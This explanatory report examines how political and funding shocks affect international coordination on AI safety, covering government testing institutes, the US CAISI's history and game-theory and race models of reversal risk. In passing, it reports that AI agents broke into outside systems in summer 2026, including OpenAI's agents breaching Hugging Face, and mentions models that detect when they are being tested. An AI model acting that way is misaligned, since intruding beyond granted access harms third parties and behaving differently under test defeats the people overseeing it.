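# How political and funding shocks affect coordination on AI safety

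## What coordination on AI safety consists of and who pays for it

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether people misuse it or a system acts in ways its makers did not intend. Much of this work crosses company and national borders, because people in most countries can use a model once it is released, and one firm's careful testing does little to prevent harm from a model that a rival releases carelessly. Governments, companies and researchers therefore try to coordinate, which means adjusting what they do in response to each other to reach a shared goal. They may test models together, agree on rules, pool research or hold back when others do.

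Scholars define "coordination" differently. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word for parties that endorse common goals and pursue them separately, and uses "collaboration" for parties that do the work jointly. By these definitions, the ministerial statement that 27 countries and the EU signed in Seoul is coordination, and a joint test by the American and British institutes is collaboration. The distinction matters because signing a statement costs far less than running a joint test. Here, "coordination" covers both.

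*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives the standard economic reason why coordination tends to fall short. Everyone benefits, but the costs fall on whoever slows a product, narrows its use or keeps staff ready for an emergency, so each party does best by letting the others pay. Mengesha discusses the narrower subject of preparing for AI emergencies, but the reasoning also applies to tests and research.

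### Four kinds of coordination

Joint testing of models by governments is the most developed kind of coordination on AI safety. A testing institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, often before their release. Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its researchers remove many of the restrictions on the public version of a model, give the model hard tasks such as finding flaws in software, and share what they learn with the developer, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains. They cannot approve or ban models. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has changed its name twice since 2023 and also needs developers' consent to test their models. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed to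 give it pre-release access, meaning permission to test a model before the public gets it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

In 2024, governments launched the Network, an international group of AI safety institutes whose ten members are nine countries and the EU. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes how the members divided the work in their third joint exercise, in July 2025, which tested AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks and nine languages. France and Kenya wrote new tasks, and six members translated the material and checked the results in their own languages. Britain led a strand on hacking, in which British, Australian and EU testers ran the same two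 models from the same baseline and then each varied different settings. The participants cared more about method than scores, because earlier rounds had shown that small changes in method can change the results a lot. If a member drops out of such an exercise, the others lose its testers and its languages. In July 2026 the Network finished its first guidance on good testing practice, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises.

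Legislatures pay for most of this through departmental budgets. Canada set aside CA$50 million over five years for its institute, and Australia set aside A$29.9 million over four. Developers contribute the models. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* suggests that they get national security expertise in return that they could not find elsewhere, though Microsoft has testing partnerships in two countries and so has reasons to speak well of them.

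Governments also coordinate through law, either by sharing one law or by writing separate laws that a company can satisfy together. The EU's AI Act applies across all 27 member states. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run evaluations and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Governments can also start working toward compatible rules before they legislate. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments promised to work on interoperable security standards. Taxpayers fund the regulators, and companies pay for the measures the law requires of them.

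Agreeing on a shared research agenda costs much less than carrying it out. In May 2026, a meeting organised by Singapore produced a common list of priorities for safety research, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. One priority was tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. American and Chinese scientists had already been working together for years. Bucknall and colleagues found that China became the largest source of foreign co-authors for American safety researchers in 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. They write that governments hesitate because joint work can expose sensitive information or make a rival's models more capable. They think joint work on shared protocols and methods for verifying agreements is safer. Carrying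 out a shared research agenda takes grants, which come from public research budgets, foundations and wealthy individuals.

Developers also make commitments alongside one another. In the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, American companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as designed, and to try to stop their tools from hacking into other systems (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). In November, the corporate signatories of the Paris call for AI safety and security promised some independent testing, early warnings and the shutdown of systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety* reports that six countries and ten companies back the call. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) counts seven companies and notes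 that the French presidency gave no timetable or sanctions. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign.

In a more concrete case, also in November, OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators deep access to its internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Developers pay for such commitments from revenue and investors' money. Among the evaluators, METR and Transluce are nonprofits that depend on donations and grants, while Goodfire has venture investors.

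### The main bodies

Few of these arrangements have their own statute, though CAISI may get one. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the office into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to approve the money separately.

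| Body or arrangement | Legal basis | Source of money |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Directorate of a government department, with no power to compel access | The department's budget, which Parliament votes |
| CAISI | Office within the US Commerce Department, with voluntary testing agreements | Congressional appropriations |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission, with powers under the AI Act | EU budget |
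| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Unit within a federal department | Federal budget |
| The Network | Agreement among governments | Members supply staff and computing power |
| White House Accord | Voluntary text that companies signed | The companies |
| Outside evaluators | Agreements with individual developers | Donations, grants, fees and investment, depending on the evaluator |

### What counts as a shock

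A shock is an abrupt increase or decrease in political backing or money that partners had not planned for. In a recent example, unnamed sources told Politico that in September 2026 the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays the account. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed itself, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) repeated the report. Both the request, which went against coordination, and the reversal, which favoured it, count as shocks.

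Partners can plan for some changes only in part. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the US government a model up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. (An executive order is a president's directive to federal agencies, which a later president can revoke without Congress.) A British official who read the order in June had some warning that American testers might get models first. Elections are similar because partners know the date in advance but not the result. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. A month later, it was still unclear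 what they would do about AI.

A slow trend can develop without any single decision, and partners can see it coming. The AI Security Institute has measured one such trend on hacking tasks, where leading open models, which anyone can download, now perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. As the lag shrinks, early access to closed models gives testers less time before similar abilities are freely available. Someone who saw joint testing lose influence in 2026 could easily blame politics for the part of that decline this trend caused.

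An AI accident is not a shock in this sense either. It may set one off, if it moves politicians or investors.

### What a shock can change

Legal authority is the power to act whether or not others agree, for instance to demand a model or fine a company. UK AISI has no such power over developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on their goodwill and that only legislation could change that. A political shift can also add authority. The American AI Security Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House in November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release.

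Authority is of little use without capacity, which means staff, computing power and access to models. A body can lose any one of these while keeping the others. If Politico's account is right, UK AISI had researchers and computing power in September but lacked access to the newest models. A budget cut can leave a body with access to models but no staff to use it.

Partners' expectations of one another can change even when law and capacity do not, and they can take longer to repair. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he added that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue in an opinion piece that the institute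 should build up work that does not depend on early access, such as setting requirements for British testing firms and studying how to verify what AI systems do. If it follows that advice, an interruption of a few weeks will have changed the direction of British work well after the models became available again.

Doubt of this kind can weaken cooperation before anyone defects. Mengesha cites experiments in which players must jointly pay to avert a climate disaster. When the players did not know where the danger point was, contributions collapsed, even among people who preferred to cooperate, because each expected the others to contribute less.

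### Why cause is hard to establish

A shock caused an outcome if events would have gone differently without the shock, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Medical researchers address this problem by studying many patients and assigning treatments at random. The Network has only ten members and there is only one White House, so a single unusual country can determine the result of any comparison.

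Shocks also come in clusters. Between September and November 2026, the White House reportedly intervened in British testing and backed down, companies signed the accord, governments and companies issued the Paris call, and an election changed control of Congress. AI agents had broken into outside systems that summer. OpenAI made its agreement with its four evaluators during this period, and wrote that the work would support its commitments under the accord. ITPro reads this as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, but the statement doesn't go that far. OpenAI also had to answer for the summer's incidents, including its agents' breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and California sued it over such failures in the same week as the agreement. Any of these pressures might have been enough to prompt the agreement.

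UK AISI lost some of its access to models before the reported White House request. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, about three weeks before the request was reported, and the institute did not have access to it. Its director wrote that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to that model, and that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either Anthropic's own caution or an American policy that nobody had yet reported may explain the earlier loss.

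Models meanwhile kept getting more capable. Stronger models give governments more reason to test them and developers more reason to guard what they have built, so coordination may grow or shrink after a shock for reasons unrelated to the shock.

Causal claims can be sorted into three grades. The best rest on a documented decision, where the record shows who decided what, and either the text of the decision made the change or the people responsible gave the shock as their reason. For example, CAISI said that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 testing agreements to fit the priorities of President Trump's AI Action Plan, which documents the link from a political change to the terms of testing.

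An inference is plausible when the timing fits and there is a known way the shock could have caused the result, but no record settles whether it did. The September interruption falls in this category. The sources were unnamed, neither company had answered ITPro by the time it published, and British ministers have never confirmed a wider loss of access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days. That is also the gap between Politico's report of 24 September and the Telegraph's of 11 October, so the figure may reflect when the reports were published rather than how long the interruption lasted.

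Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October, two days after the Telegraph's report. Little besides the timing suggests that they did so as insurance against Washington. The Cabinet Office's announcement presents the renewal as the next step in a 2024 agreement and does not mention the episode.

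## Why the risk of a reversal weakens agreements before it happens

An agreement can weaken while all its signatories are still keeping it. Governments and companies keep burdensome promises partly because they expect to benefit from their partners' promises in later years. If a partner's government may soon walk away, those benefits are less certain, and breaking the promise now becomes more attractive. Reversal risk is the chance in a given period that a partner's government abandons an agreement. It is hard to measure, but a simple game theory model shows how it weakens agreements and why it does more damage when cheating is hard to detect.

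### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Two governments might agree to test new AI models and warn each other about any serious danger they find. A warning can embarrass the company that built the model or reveal something useful to a competitor, so each government would like to receive warnings without sending any. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma and describe it with four payoffs. A government gets T (for "temptation") if it cheats while its partner cooperates, and the partner gets S (for "sucker"). Each gets R (for "reward") if both cooperate and P (for "punishment") if both cheat. The payoffs rank T > R > P > S. In a single round, cheating gives a government a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both cheat and get P, although both would have preferred R.

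Repetition can change this, because a government that cheats now may lose its partner's cooperation later. McGillivray and Smith, in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (2000), describe the harshest version of this threat, the "grim trigger", in which each side cooperates until the other cheats and then never cooperates again. The grim trigger sustains cooperation if d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), where d is the discount factor, a measure of patience. At d = 0.9, a benefit next year is worth 90% of the same benefit today.

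This formula assumes that every cheat is detected and that the agreement would otherwise last forever. Neither is assured for AI agreements, so the model needs two more quantities. Let h be the yearly risk of a reversal and q the chance that a partner detects a cheat in the year it happens. Assume for now that a reversal or a detected cheat ends cooperation permanently and leaves both sides with P.

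It is easiest to count only what a government gets above P, since it can have P without any agreement. A year of cooperation brings R − P. The agreement survives into the next year with probability 1 − h, and the government discounts that year by d. The total value of cooperating is therefore V = (R − P) + d(1 − h)V, which gives

V = (R − P) / [1 − d(1 − h)].

A government that cheats gets T − P this year. It can do the same next year only if no reversal happens and its partner notices nothing, which has probability (1 − h)(1 − q). The total value of cheating is

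C = (T − P) / [1 − d(1 − h)(1 − q)].

Cooperation holds when V is at least as large as C, or

(R − P)[1 − d(1 − h)(1 − q)] ≥ (T − P)[1 − d(1 − h)].

When h = 0 and q = 1, this becomes the grim-trigger condition above. A government that considers cheating once and then complying again faces the same condition.

### A worked example

All the numbers here are illustrative. Let T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. The condition then reduces to

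d(1 − h) ≥ 1/(1 + q).

The left side measures how much the future of the agreement matters, and the right side is the threshold it has to reach for cooperation to hold. With d = 0.9 and a reversal risk of 25% a year, the left side is 0.675. If partners detect half of all cheating, the threshold is 0.667 and cooperation just holds. If a budget cut halves detection to 25%, the threshold rises to 0.8 and cooperation fails.

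| Reversal risk h | Detection q | d(1 − h) | Threshold | Value of cooperating | Value of cheating | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.667 | 6.2 | 6.0 | holds |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.675 | 0.8 | 6.2 | 8.1 | fails |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.855 | 0.667 | 13.8 | 7.0 | holds |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.855 | 0.8 | 13.8 | 11.1 | holds |

The same cut does no visible harm when reversal risk is only 5%. The failure in the second row would look like the result of a budget decision, but the agreement could have survived that decision if political risk had not already used up its margin. With d = 0.9, the agreement holds at a yearly reversal risk of up to 44% if detection is certain, 26% if q is 0.5, and 11% if q is 0.25.

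In practice, the risk of a reversal is also uneven, because much of it falls at elections. Suppose that an election every four years has an even chance of producing a government that scraps the agreement, and that there is no risk between elections. The average risk is 12.5% a year. If that risk were spread evenly, cooperation would require a q of at least 0.27. Because it all falls at the election, cooperation instead requires a q of at least 0.24 in the year after a vote and 0.43 in the last year before the next one. A partner that expects cheating in that last year also has less reason to cooperate in the years before it.

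Temptation can change too. McGillivray and Smith give an example in which T is normally 4, R is 3 and P is 2, so cooperation requires d to be at least 0.5. If an outside event raises T to 10 for one period, the required d rises to 0.875. An AI model of unusual military or commercial value might similarly increase the temptation to break an agreement to share it.

### Whose promises last

So far the model has treated a country as a single player. McGillivray and Smith separate the leader from the citizens and propose that partners punish a leader who cheated but not the successor. Citizens can then restore cooperation by replacing the leader, and they will do so if losing the cooperation would hurt them more than replacing the leader. This gives a leader who wants to stay in office an extra reason to keep promises. If c is the yearly value of holding office, an accountable leader will keep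 the agreement as long as d ≥ (T − R)/(T − R + c). With T = 5, R = 3 and c = 8, the leader keeps it even at d = 0.2.

The main example is Jordan. After the Gulf War, the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because King Hussein had refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When he died in February 1999, they quickly offered the new regime money and trade, although his son Abdullah had made few if any substantial policy changes. One case cannot establish the theory that states punish individual leaders, but this one is hard to explain if they punish whole nations instead.

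In *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation* (1999), Brett Ashley Leeds argued that leaders who answer to voters can make more credible promises. In *Democratic Commitments* (2000), Lisa Martin argued that when a legislature takes part in making an agreement, partners learn more about whether the country will carry it out than they do when the executive makes it alone.

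Much of this may not apply to AI. The argument from accountability depends on voters noticing and caring about broken promises, and few voters follow the terms on which testing institutes share results with each other. Elections make a sitting leader more careful about breaking promises, but they also regularly bring in new leaders who never made those promises. Most agreements among testing institutes are executive arrangements of the kind Martin distrusted, and in 2025 a new US administration showed how quickly such policy can change.

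Governments that foresee this can try to reduce h in advance. Terry Moe, in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), argued that politicians who expect to lose power bind the agencies they create with rules that make them harder for opponents to take over, even if the agencies work less well as a result. Rui de Figueiredo's model in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (2002) implies that this appeals most to groups that are unlikely to win power again soon. David Lewis, in *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), studied American agencies created since 1946 and found that Congress gave them more protection from the president when the other party held the White House.

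If protective rules have the drawbacks Moe describes and make a testing institute slower or less able to hire, they lower both h and q, and the agreement may be no safer than before.

### Models of an AI race

The repeated game describes partners who already have an agreement, while AI race models describe how far developers cut safety without one. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

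If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero when µ is at least en. With two teams and µ = 1, the chance is zero at e = 0.5 and 50% at e = 1. With five teams, it is 80% at e = 1. A political shock that turns partner countries hostile would raise e, which could increase the risk abruptly, as in the two-team case.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1.5, their formulas give a 25% chance of disaster when teams know nothing about capabilities, 50% when each knows only its own, and 52% when each knows both. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety. In the repeated game, better detection supports cooperation because it reveals broken promises, and a partner can respond to those by withdrawing cooperation. That response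 is impossible in a race that happens only once.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make this criticism of the older model and build one in which two firms can watch each other and react. Each firm develops its technology until it decides to stop, and it can't restart. Further development raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once that risk is high enough relative to the profit from continuing, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does, so the problem becomes "coordination, not competition". If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they avoid developing past that point. If they find out too slowly, racing forever becomes self-sustaining.

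Trust matters separately from detection. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm might be a type that never stops, whatever its rival does. If firms think this is likely enough, they race until disaster strikes, even when both would prefer to stop. A partner country whose next government may abandon a pause looks rather like such a firm, although the model does not include governments.

Detecting sooner whether a rival has stopped does not always help firms cooperate. In one example, each firm gives its rival only about an 8% chance of being willing to stop. The firms can still agree to stop at the same moment if news of each other's actions arrives slowly. When the average delay falls below about 2.3 units of time, each firm prefers to wait and see whether the other has stopped, and the agreement collapses. Cooperation becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about 0.56. *Strategic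 Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds that verification slows the race during development but adds instability near the end, when one side may try to break away.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause development and resume it later, rather than having to stop for ever. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a share of the fastest possible speed of development. Firms can either race or "pace", which means developing only as fast as safety research advances. Which of these lasts depends on how dangerous racing is, how much a firm's own progress raises its profits (α) and how much a rival's progress lowers them (β). Pacing can last only if the danger level is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and racing stops being an equilibrium above (1 − g)α.

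Between these levels, both outcomes can last, and which one occurs depends on what firms expect of each other. In the example for this middle range, a leading firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races too. The difference is small, but the firm will still race unless it expects its rival to slow down too.

The timing of detection also matters in this middle range. Firms can hide progress in internal models for some period L, so a firm that cheats gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds. Pacing survives only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside companies, such as METR, could shorten this period. Cutting the evaluators' funding would presumably lengthen it, much as a budget cut lowers q in the repeated game.

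Funding for safety research affects the model through g. Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and the danger level is constant at 0.7. If g is 0.5, pacing requires a danger level of only 0.5, so it is possible. If lost funding slows safety research to g = 0.25, pacing requires a danger level of 0.75, which is above the actual level, so firms race. These numbers are again illustrative, and the model has only two firms, which care only about profit.

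### Where the repeated game fits badly

The assumption that a reversal ends cooperation for good is the easiest to fault. The reported American request that kept new models from British testers lasted a few weeks, and British ministers later said that testing was continuing. Restarts can make an agreement much stronger. With d = 0.9, h = 0.25 and q = 0.25, cooperation failed when reversals were permanent, but it holds if the agreement has an even chance of restarting each year after a reversal and detected cheating still ends it for good. If the agreement is just as likely to restart after detected cheating, cooperation fails even when detection is certain, because the punishment is too short to deter cheating.

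Partners gain from forgiving a change of government only if they can tell it apart from cheating. This is hard because a new government that stops sharing test results may have changed its policy openly, or it may be using the change of government as cover for cheating. Partners may also wrongly accuse a government of cheating, which ends cooperation and has the same effect in the model as a higher h.

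The game also gives each side only two moves, but in practice a nervous partner can keep its promises while preparing for the agreement to fail. Britain, for example, could deepen its work with Canada or build up research that does not depend on early access to American models. Such hedging is sensible, but it raises P, the payoff a country gets without the agreement. The country then has less to lose if it is caught cheating, so the agreement has to offer more to last. In the worked example with h = 0.25 and q = 0.5, raising P from 1 to 2 lifts the threshold from 0.667 to 0.8, and the agreement fails.

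Fear of a reversal can speed up a deal as well as weaken it. If a new government would refuse to sign at all, waiting a year multiplies the value of the deal by d(1 − h). In the example, a year's delay reduces the deal's value by 32.5% when h is 0.25, and by 14.5% when h is 0.05. An outgoing government therefore has the strongest reason to sign when its partners have the most reason to doubt that the deal will last. In November 2024, two months before a new US president took office, the American and Chinese leaders agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The timing is consistent with this reasoning but does not establish that fear of a reversal prompted the agreement.

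The most serious objection is that many AI agreements may not be prisoner's dilemmas. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that AI governance is a many-player prisoner's dilemma, and that repetition cannot sustain cooperation because the players are not patient enough and cannot observe each other well enough. It is a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance, and it treats AI governance as one game in which each player chooses between two options. A prisoner's dilemma is a plausible model of an agreement to slow development, where a firm that cheats can gain a lead. It fits the Network's guidance on testing much less well, because an institute that secretly used a different method would mostly make its own results harder to compare with everyone else's.

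In a case like this, T is no larger than R, and the condition for cooperation holds at any h and q. Reversal risk can still stop partners from joining. Suppose that adopting a common standard is worth 3 if a partner also adopts it and 0 if the partner does not, while staying out is worth 1. Adopting is then worth at least as much as staying out if the partner is at least one-third likely to follow through, so a 25% risk of reversal would not prevent adoption, but general doubt about whether anyone else will adopt the standard might.

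This kind of doubt is easier to reduce than temptation. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and governments would file in advance what they would do in particular emergencies, and suggests that this transparency may achieve a good deal without legal commitments. That is more convincing for shared standards than for mutual restraint, because under mutual restraint a party can file a plan and still profit from ignoring it. The proposal partly addresses this with bonds that a party would forfeit if it failed to act.

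Some cooperation does not depend on a partner's promises. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and the United States gained from safer Soviet weapons even if it got nothing in return.

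## How a new US government undid AI policy made by executive order

On the day he took office in January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI. His administration later renamed the government's testing institute and changed its mission, but the institute kept testing American models, and more developers signed agreements with it. How much of the old policy survived depended largely on the legal basis of each part.

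### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023, and in its opening words he relied on the general authority that the Constitution and the laws give a president. The order directed the Commerce Secretary to make companies report on their most powerful models and on large computing clusters. The requirement covered general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which was above the estimates for any model then on the market. Developers had to report their training plans, their protections against theft of the finished model, and the results of their tests for dangerous abilities.

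The power to demand these reports came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. ARI, an AI policy advocacy group, notes that this choice caused some controversy. In *House Document 118-75*, Biden also told Congress that he was using an emergency powers law for two subsections on foreigners who rent American computing power. Both laws existed before the order and outlasted it, but they allow a president to ask for such information without requiring the next president to do so.

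Much of the rest of the order gave agencies tasks and deadlines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses the testing institute, had 270 days to write guidelines for safe AI development. It also had to adapt its existing risk framework to generative AI and start work on benchmarks for auditing AI capabilities, according to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, a chart of the order by the law firm Brownstein.

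### What the revocation ended and what survived

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) quotes the party's reason, that the order "hinders AI innovation, and imposes radical left-wing ideas". Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 119-28* (2025) contains his formal notice to Congress.

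The instruction to collect reports from developers ended that day, and so did the agencies' duty to finish their remaining tasks. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished it, so no regulation kept the requirement in force after the order ended.

Agencies' existing work did not lapse automatically. A second order, of 23 January, required the president's advisers to review every action agencies had taken under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025). National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* described the revocation's full effect as still unclear. Some of Biden's other AI policies also stayed in place for the time being, including a national security memorandum and an order on infrastructure. CFR, a foreign policy think tank, thought the administration might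 keep such policies but cut the burdensome parts, replace them, or repeal them without a replacement.

That February, a foreign institute planning a joint test could not have known whether its American partner would still exist by the summer. ARI hoped that the American institute or a successor would carry on, and warned that closing it would leave a vacuum.

The US AI Safety Institute survived the revocation of Biden's executive order on AI because the order had not created it. The Commerce Department had set it up inside NIST, an existing agency, and its agreements with developers were voluntary. But Congress had never written the institute's duties into law, so the new Commerce Secretary could rename it and change its work without a vote.

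### From safety institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at Britain's AI Safety Summit. Elizabeth Kelly became its director in February 2024 and its first $10 million came in March, according to EA Crux Project's online reference page *US AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements later that year. A consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, founded alongside the institute, grew from about 200 members to about 280. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found no public record of the consortium's meetings or achievements.

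In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In an announcement quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, his department complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. The centre would support American innovation, examine foreign systems and represent the United States in international discussions.

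CAISI's emphasis had shifted by March 2026, when a NIST (2026) presentation listed its priorities as spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging its adoption abroad, tracking competition with China, and keeping American AI secure. The consortium dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026. NIST explained that the group had expanded its goals to include innovation and adoption, as the administration's AI Action Plan had recommended. Even so, one of the consortium's six new task groups covers risks and impacts, and another covers chemical and biological security.

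CAISI's testing changed relatively little after the renaming. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently provided versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the models could do. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed work in classified settings.

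### Directors, staff and developers' confidence

Kelly left in February 2025, shortly after the change of president. The more unusual departures came in 2026. In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, left after four days as director. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says he was fired. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished Wall Street Journal story, says the White House abruptly asked him to resign. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives the same explanation, but neither article names an official who confirms it.

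Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department in Trump's first term, took over. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reported in July that Fall was leaving after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director while the administration looked for a permanent one. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI still had no permanent leader.

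Losses among the rest of the staff are harder to trace. On 20 January 2025 Trump froze most federal hiring for 90 days, according to a U.S. Chamber of Commerce summary. The freeze probably made it harder to replace people who left, but no public source shows how many posts it affected at the institute. The Associated Press mentions departures but gives no number. However, Transformer wrote in July 2026 that CAISI was widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington. They included Paul Christiano, who led CAISI's safety work and had once been head of model alignment at OpenAI.

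Developers behaved as if they still had confidence in these people. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all agreed to testing in May 2026, and in June OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI had an interest in this, since a civilian office that relies on voluntary agreements may suit a developer better than a security agency would. Its support is still evidence that the change of government did not drive American companies away.

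Two further events raised doubts about whether CAISI could act independently. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found that the announcement of the three new agreements had disappeared within a week. Unnamed sources later told the Journal that the White House had ordered its removal while officials completed an executive order. In June, the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested Mythos a few days earlier, but Transformer concluded that CAISI's findings had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among senior officials and business leaders.

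### The halt in published evaluations

That June, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out Trump's 2 June order on early government access to models, according to the Journal's unnamed sources. They said National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI continued testing models internally. Some officials thought Cairncross wanted more control over evaluations, and others complained that Trump's order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that the whole administration was working closely together.

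CAISI published at least some of its research in 2026, so the Associated Press's November statement that it had stopped doing so is too broad. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, is dated 8 July, and NIST (2026) released it on 17 July. According to the report, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. NIST's news list also includes a joint exercise with UK AISI and, under the office's newest name, a guide to preparing for incidents during model training and evaluation.

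The halt either covered only American models or lasted only a few weeks. The first seems likelier, because members of Congress began asking in August why reports on the safety of certain systems had stopped. If so, other governments can still learn from CAISI what a Chinese model can do, but they have lost a public source on American models. Transformer points out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none, though CAISI may have reported some privately.

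### How far one step led to the next

The dates suggest that the government first removed the policy's authority, then the institute lost leaders and some of its standing with partners, and finally the institute published less. There is good evidence for most of these steps, but much less evidence that each one caused the next.

| Step | Date | Evidence that it happened | Evidence for the reason |
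|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation of Biden's order | January 2025 | Official texts | The Republican platform states it |
| New name and mission | June 2025 | Commerce Department announcement | The announcement states it |
| Removal of Burns | April 2026 | Several news reports | Opinions of unnamed officials |
| Halt in public assessments | June 2026 | Unnamed sources, with a later report on a Chinese model | Unnamed sources cite the June order |
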